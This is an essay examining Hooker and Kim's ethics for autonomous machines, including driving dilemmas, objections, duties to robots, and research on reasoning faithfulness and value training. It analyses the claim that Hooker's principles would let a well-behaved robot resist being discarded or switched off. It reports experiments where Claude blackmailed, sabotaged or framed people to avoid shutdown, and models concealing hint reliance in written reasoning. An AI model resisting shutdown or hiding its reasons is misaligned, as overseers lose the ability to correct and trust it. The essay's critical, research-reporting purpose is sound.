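Here U(A) is the total net expected utility of action A in circumstances C, counting everyone it affects. E(B) holds if the alternative action B is available in those circumstances, can be generalized and respects autonomy. The agent must be able to believe rationally that no such alternative would produce more total net expected utility than A. Sending an innocent manager to prison to please ten thousand stockholders is excluded from this comparison because it violates her autonomy. An honest mistake about consequences is not wrong, because the principle concerns what the agent could rationally believe, not what happened.

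The derivation of the utilitarian principle is incomplete. Kim and colleagues argue that anyone who uses means must value some end, such as happiness, for its own sake, and that because reason is universal, he must regard that end as valuable for anyone. They leave it to "a utilitarian" to conclude that he must maximize the sum of that value across people. In a note they accept that he might instead maximize the welfare of the worst-off person, as Rawls's theory suggests, or combine the two aims. They use the simple sum because it seems close enough for many practical purposes, which is a reasonable engineering decision, but coherence does not require it.

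One example is a driver who wants to join a main road. In some countries, drivers push into the traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere, other drivers don't expect it, so pushing in could cause an accident and waiting has the higher expected utility. The designer of a self-driving car can find out which practice applies by studying what local drivers consider acceptable.

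Hooker returns to the alternatives to a simple sum in work on group fairness, which concerns how systems that award loans or select job candidates treat different groups. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, evaluate such systems with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one score. They use alpha fairness, where *uᵢ* is the utility of person *i* and must be positive:

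- W = Σ *uᵢ*^(1−α) / (1−α), if α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1
- W = Σ log *uᵢ*, if α = 1

At α = 0 this is total utility. A larger α gives more weight to people who are badly off, and as α approaches infinity only the worst-off person counts. In the model that Chen and colleagues study, selecting equal shares of both groups usually corresponds to an α below 1. The widely used value of 1 often favors selecting a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other, except when selection would harm some of its members, as when people given mortgages they cannot repay face eviction. In *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, Hooker proposes training neural networks to maximize a function of this kind, and *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies alpha fairness both within groups and between them. Hooker's account of coherent reasons does not determine the value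 of α, so someone still has to choose it.

### A pedestrian in the road

Kim and colleagues' hardest driving example involves a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car, with one person in it, follows close behind. If the driver does not brake, he is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is inconsistent with her plans. If he brakes, the car behind may hit him, but it may also stop in time. Failing to brake therefore violates the pedestrian's autonomy and braking violates nobody's, so the driver must brake. Kim and colleagues see no need to check utility, because braking is the only option left. They remark in the 2019 version that this is not a trolley problem, since only one of the options is certain to hurt anyone.

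The verdict is sensible, but the argument for it leaves out how likely the crash is and how many people it would kill. Suppose the vehicle behind is a minibus carrying ten people, and braking has a 90% chance of killing them all. Braking still passes the autonomy test, because a safe stop is possible, and not braking still fails it. The driver must therefore brake, even though this saves one person at the expense of nine expected deaths. Now suppose the pedestrian has a 1% chance of jumping clear. Both plans then pass the autonomy test, so the utility test decides, and the driver must not brake, because the expected deaths are 0.99 if he drives on and 9 if he brakes. Hooker could count near-certainty as certainty, but this would only move the point at which the verdict reverses. And when every option carries only a modest risk, as in most driving, the autonomy principle doesn't rule out any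 of them, and the choice depends entirely on utility.

The designer of a self-driving car faces the reverse problem. Suppose the cars in a fleet brake hard a million times a year, with a one in ten thousand chance each time of killing someone in the car behind. The designer can hope that any particular stop will be safe but cannot rationally deny that the braking rule will kill people, about a hundred a year. The rule therefore looks like the bomb in the crowd, so it violates joint autonomy. A rule of not braking also violates it, so the designer has no permissible rule.

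A similar question arises about the Ford Pinto, which Hooker discusses in the first chapter of *Taking Ethics Seriously*. The car's fuel tank could explode in a low-speed rear-end collision, and Ford decided against an $11 fix because it judged that the cost outweighed the benefit. Any one buyer would probably be safe, but Ford could not reasonably believe that all of them would be. Ford's decision therefore seems to violate joint autonomy, which counts in the principle's favor, but by the same reasoning, so would selling any car in large numbers. The most promising way to avoid that conclusion is to appeal to consent. Kim and colleagues allow consent to be implied, and people who use roads arguably accept the ordinary risks of traffic. How much the autonomy principle forbids then depends on what counts as consent.

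### McDonald's counterexamples

McDonald thinks the autonomy principle forbids too much. In his example, two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, and the one who reaches the table first takes it. That guest has thwarted the other's plan but done nothing wrong. This objection mostly fails. An ordinary guest plans to take the slice if she gets there first, and two guests cannot both get there first, so their reasons cannot apply together. McDonald misses this because he thinks this part of the test requires only that the two people's reasons differ. The objection succeeds only if both guests plan to have the slice no matter what, and then the recursive definition does not determine whose plan is ethical.

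He also objects that the utility principle is too demanding. A self-driving car that maximized utility might respond to a request to go and buy brie by suggesting better uses of its owner's time. But the utility test applies to the designer's rule, and a rule of taking passengers where they want to go probably does more good, because few people would buy a car that argued with them. The objection is stronger when it concerns the passenger, who could spend the afternoon helping others. Hooker cannot easily relax the principle for the passenger, because he needs it to condemn people who never help strangers.

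McDonald's other cases involve consent. He imagines someone who plans to be sold into slavery, or who signs a contract that allows others to mistreat him. Since the mistreatment is part of the person's own plan, it does not seem to violate his autonomy, and if it maximizes utility it even becomes obligatory. McDonald cites the papers of 2018 and 2021 but not Hooker's article, which requires the consent to be a coherent plan in its own right. That condition does not clearly rule out slavery, because someone who sells himself to pay his family's debts has an intelligible reason. The article's other conditions are more useful against such cases. Someone who sells himself cannot foresee which of his future plans an owner will block, so his consent is hardly informed, and people seldom accept such terms if they have realistic alternatives. The objection still applies when a well-informed person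 with good alternatives agrees to some specific humiliation. Hooker's tests allow this if it does enough good, and he would not count our discomfort as evidence against that verdict.

In the case McDonald calls Lock, the buyer of a self-driving car agrees that it will keep him locked in unless he is about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number. McDonald assumes that the agreement maximizes utility, which is doubtful, since locking people in cars would frighten and endanger them. But the case is more damaging than McDonald realizes, because the interference principle seems to allow the lock even without an agreement. The lock prevents only actions that do less than the most good, and by Kim and colleagues' definition a plan that violates the utility principle is unethical. Hooker can reply that people rarely know what would do the most good, so a driver can usually rationally believe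 that going home for dinner is as good as anything else. But once the driver knows he could do more good elsewhere, stopping him from going home no longer violates his autonomy.

This is the most serious problem that McDonald's cases reveal. Hooker could solve it by protecting plans that fail only the utility test, which would also remove the circularity between the two principles. But he would have to give up the claim that every unethical plan lacks coherent reasons.

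Veer is set in a future where everyone travels in self-driving cars and has agreed to a policy for unavoidable crashes. A car may save its occupants by swerving toward one pedestrian, or toward a group of pedestrians smaller than the number of people in the car. In any real society this consent would be defective, because children cannot give it and nobody can realistically avoid roads. The policy also saves no lives on balance when a car kills one pedestrian to save one occupant. If McDonald stipulates that everyone agrees freely and restricts the policy to cases where it saves lives, Hooker's tests permit it. That may not count against the tests, since everyone would have accepted a small risk in exchange for a larger reduction in risk.

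McDonald wants to exclude all these cases with Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating any person, oneself included, merely as a means. The formula fits the slavery contract well but Veer badly, because the car's occupants do not use the pedestrian for anything and would be just as safe if the sidewalk were empty. McDonald also points out that the formula creates a positive duty to further other people's ends, whereas Hooker's principles only restrict what an agent may do. But he concedes that it is not obvious how to give the formula to a machine, since telling a person from a thing, or a means from a *mere* means, takes ethical insight. Adding it to the system would therefore bring back the kind of moral judgment that Hooker and Kim set out to avoid.

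## Whether a truly autonomous machine must be ethical

In the examples so far, the agent with obligations is the person who writes the machine's rules. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* is about machines that form their own plans. Hooker wrote the first version alone in 2018, and he and Kim published a revision in *AI Magazine* in 2019. They argue that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, and that many people fear such machines, which nobody would control, because they have a poor idea of autonomy.

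### Autonomy and independence

AI researchers usually define autonomy as independence from human control. In one definition that Hooker and Kim quote, an autonomous agent acts on its environment "in pursuit of its own agenda". California's law on self-driving cars counts a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. A machine that is merely independent can be dangerous even when people choose its goals, because it chooses how to pursue them. For example, a care robot with the goal of making dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave.

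Hooker and Kim object that these definitions leave out rationality. A child who says that 2 + 2 is 5, and defends this as an autonomous choice, has misunderstood what autonomy is. They think that someone who claims the same freedom to harm the innocent is making the same mistake. Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
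3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for the coherence of reasons.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

The first step is a definition that comes from the dual standpoint theory, and it must be read as "if and only if" for the argument to work. The third step relies on the generalization and autonomy principles. Under these principles, the reasons for a lie of convenience contradict each other, so they cannot explain the lie, and it is mere behavior, like a hiccup.

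But reasons need very little coherence to explain an action. "He wanted the watch and saw no cameras" explains a theft. Hooker and Kim themselves accept a modest standard in a note about a driver who avoids a bridge where he once had an accident. The bridge may be as safe as any other route, but crossing it makes him nervous and he dislikes that, which they count as a coherent explanation. The thief's reasons are just as coherent unless choosing to steal also means choosing that everyone steal. The argument depends on that doubtful premise, because without it thieves and liars already have reasons coherent enough to explain what they do.

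### A robot that explains itself

In the 2018 version, Hooker imagines asking a household robot why it has not done the dishes. The robot answers that its mechanic found its joints starting to rust at a checkup and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. Hooker holds that an owner who can routinely have conversations like this may rationally regard the robot as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. The robot doesn't need feelings. It also doesn't need a reason for every movement of its arms, since people also drive and brush their teeth out of habit.

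The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that it is irrational to deny the agency of other people, but Hooker is not certain that this argument also requires owners to regard their machines as agents. He settles for a weaker claim, that someone who chooses to interact with a machine as an agent is committed to treating it as one. An owner's obligations to a machine then depend on how he interacts with it, and an owner who only gave orders and never asked for reasons would owe it nothing. This result is awkward for Hooker because he himself points out that people have refused to see humans of other races as agents.

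According to the 2019 version, a machine would have to supply a reason for every action in order to form its own plans, so any neural network it relied on would have to provide reasons along with choices. The machine would also have to find the general plan behind its specific ones and work out what would happen if everyone adopted that plan, which requires rational beliefs about facts, such as how drivers respond to sirens. Hooker and Kim called this "an extremely daunting challenge" and thought that engineers might meet it only in limited domains, such as driving or household chores.

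Language models can now hold a conversation like the one about the dishes on almost any subject. By the standard of 2018, many of them already look like agents. Whether they are agents depends on whether the reasons they give really explain what they do.

### Duties to robots

If a machine is an agent, Hooker thinks people have duties to it. An owner may not lie to his robot just because it is convenient, throw it in the trash when he wants a new one, or lock it in a closet against its will while he is on holiday, as long as it behaves properly. Destroying it would be murder, because this would prevent it from carrying out any of its plans. Hooker doubts that anyone has a duty to promote the welfare of machines, because they do not seem to him similar enough to sentient beings. He leaves the question open, since the answer does not obviously depend on agency.

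Hooker says an owner may put a robot in the closet if it does nothing but destroy the furniture while the owner is away. If it also mops the kitchen and cleans the toilet, the owner should instead install a fix that stops only the destruction. The owner may power the robot down for repairs because a fully autonomous robot would consent, knowing that it cannot do its duty while it is defective. Hooker recognizes that this view could leave people with a growing number of obsolete robots that they may not discard. He considers making robots mortal, but a machine clever enough to be autonomous may also be able to replace its own worn-out parts.

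These duties have a consequence for safety that Hooker does not discuss. If discarding a well-behaved robot is unethical, his interference principle allows the robot to prevent it, provided the robot prevents nothing else and its plan passes the other tests. For example, it could refuse to open the door to people who have come to take it away. Many engineers would instead want a machine that lets people switch it off even when their reasons are bad. Hooker's point about repairs does not resolve this, because it covers only defects. He concedes that people's preferences may change and that their machines may then work against them. Such a machine is not defective, so it has no obvious duty to accept new goals.

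### Incentives in place of responsibility

Autonomous machines seem to create a gap in responsibility. Nobody prosecutes parents when their grown children commit crimes, so perhaps nobody could hold designers responsible for machines that make their own decisions. Hooker responds by giving up the notion of responsibility. Physical and social causes determine what every agent does, and it is hard to say how far a criminal who grew up with abuse and gangs is responsible for his crimes. Hooker thinks the real purpose of "holding someone responsible" is to give people an incentive to behave well, and incentives work only because behavior has causes.

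For machines, this means repairing the ones that misbehave and making designers pay for the damage when doing so has good effects. Strict liability in American product law similarly makes manufacturers liable for defects no matter how careful they were. Hooker also requires that incentives respect autonomy, which rules out punishing an innocent engineer to deter others, even if that would have good effects.

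### Does the argument make machines safe?

Hooker predicts that superintelligent autonomous machines will not take over and oppress people, because this would violate people's autonomy. He also predicts that they will not reprogram themselves to escape ethics, because that would be unethical. He expects them to pursue the ethical goals that people give them, since ethics leaves room for many kinds of behavior.

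These predictions follow from the definition of autonomy. A machine that seized power would not count as truly autonomous, but the definition would not stop it from seizing power. The argument does not prevent anyone from building a capable, independent machine whose reasons are incoherent, and learning that its conduct was not "action" would not help the people it harmed.

Hooker and Kim expect the complaint that they offer no engineering solution. They answer that the first step is "a more sophisticated concept of autonomy", with better engineering to follow. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. They point out that a law can require designers to program a code of ethics into a machine, but an independent machine can ignore the code. A machine that tests its own reasons would be a better goal. But a machine could be able to test its reasons and still fail to do so, as people often do.

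Hooker's examples allow for an autonomous machine that sometimes acts unethically. The robot that wrecks the living room between chores is still an agent, and its owner still may not throw it out. Autonomy in this sense is a capacity, and a machine can have it without always using it. Hooker compares building autonomous machines to raising children, some of whom turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards against malfunction. The paper's title is therefore true only of a machine that always exercises its autonomy, and the argument includes no method for building one.

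Even a machine that never lapsed might be more intrusive than Hooker expects. As with McDonald's locked car, Hooker's definitions allow it to interfere with someone who knows he could be doing more good. People seldom know this, but a superintelligent machine might know it and tell them. It could then stop someone from spending an afternoon at the beach without oppressing him in Hooker's sense.

Hooker claims that if people do build superintelligent machines, autonomous ones are the best kind to have, but he does not recommend building such machines.

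### Tonkens's objection

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that creating a Kantian machine would violate Kantian ethics. White's *Autonomous Reboot* sets out this argument in order to answer it. Tonkens reasons that engineers who made a rational and free machine would have made it for their own purposes, and so would have treated it merely as a means. To treat it as an end in itself, people would have to grant it rights and a status like their own, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to do. These ethicists want a machine that always acts ethically, but Tonkens thinks that a machine whose rules determine everything it does has no free will and is not a Kantian agent.

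Hooker avoids much of this by leaving out parts of Kant. He has no separate rule against treating someone merely as a means. His autonomy principle protects an agent's plans, and a machine that does not yet exist has none. He also does not require an agent to have a will free from physical causes, so a robot with a fully predictable program can be an agent. He accepts some of the duties to machines that Tonkens expected people to reject.

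The objection still holds in one respect, because the builders decide what the machine will want. Hooker replies that a machine with built-in goals still acts on coherent reasons, and that nature and society shape people in the same way. But a company that designs a robot to want to do housework has arranged the robot's consent in advance, and the autonomy principle does not forbid this, because it protects only the plans an agent actually has. Parents also influence what their children want, but they can't specify it, and most don't do it for profit.

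White goes further than Hooker and argues that Kantian ethics requires people to create fully autonomous machines. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a genuine moral agent must be capable of immoral behavior, since for Kant the moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that might break it. It concludes that people cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behavior. Much of its apparent disagreement with Hooker, who holds that autonomous action is always ethical, is verbal, because Hooker's robots can also misbehave, but he does not count their misbehavior as action.

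### Whether a model's stated reasons explain its behavior

In 2018 Hooker suggested that a neural network might learn to "concoct reasons for its output", which designers could then check against his principles. This works only if the network does not fabricate those reasons. Researchers have since studied whether the reasoning that language models write out is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produces their answers. Hooker's proposal depends on their findings, although none of them set out to test his theory.

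*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a common method in which researchers add a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the hint affects the model's answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

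The hint test resembles Hooker's way of finding a maximal plan, which is to vary the circumstances and ask whether the agent would still do the same thing. Suppose a model is given a hint and writes that it chose answer B because the evidence favors B. Without the hint, the model has the same evidence but chooses A. The evidence was therefore not a sufficient reason, and the hint belongs in the plan. Applying the generalization principle to the written reasons would test a plan the model does not have.

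Written reasoning seems more reliable on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 research in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to reach the answer. Other experimenters cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from this work that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So if a model had to write out a long thought experiment about ambulances to reach its answer, the text might be a fairly reliable record of its reasoning.

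But newer models have less need to write out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers can also look for unstated reasons inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct that state from the description. A good reconstruction indicates that the description captured much of the information in the state. The method found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented a situation as a test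 without this appearing in its output. A tool like this could show that a machine's stated reason is false, but it would be less useful for supplying the true one. Hooker distinguishes the causes of a machine's behavior from its reasons, and an internal state is only a cause unless the machine can also offer it as a reason.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and collected over 600 responses. A language model sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. The models' reasons mostly matched their choices (an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often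 gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. This mismatch is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the hint tests, since people at different stages can make the same choice for different reasons.

### Whether teaching reasons improves conduct

Training a model on good reasons might make it behave better, even if stated reasons are an imperfect guide to its behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goals or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time.

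They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Next, they produced transcripts in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics and values, by adding instructions to the prompt and removing them before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (word fragments) reduced it to about 1%.

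In the advice transcripts, the user rather than the assistant faces a dilemma, and the assistant gives advice that fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Training on 3 million tokens of these transcripts worked as well as training on the 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on imitations of the test had not reduced misbehavior. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

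These results fit Hooker's view that a rule without its reasons is an incomplete guide to action. They do not support his account of which reasons are good, because Kutasov and colleagues took the reasons from a constitution and did not check whether the plans behind them could be generalized. Evaluating Hooker's theory would require comparing reasoning that passes his tests with equally thoughtful reasoning that fails them. The most effective added instructions also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so some of the improvement may come from those values rather than from reasoning. The reasoning in the transcripts was the model's explanation to the user, which may not be what drove its choices.

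Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their tests would not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

One of the sample responses shows how far these reasons can differ from Hooker's. The model learns that a company executive named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. After the advice training, it considers blackmail but rejects it as manipulative, an invasion of privacy and a bad precedent for AIs under threat. Blackmail would probably fail Hooker's test too. If every AI facing a shutdown used it, companies would keep employees' private messages away from AI systems, and the threat would no longer be possible. But Hooker's 2018 paper also implies that Kyle may not wipe the model if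 it is an autonomous agent and has behaved well, whereas the trained model accepts the wipe as a legitimate decision by the company.
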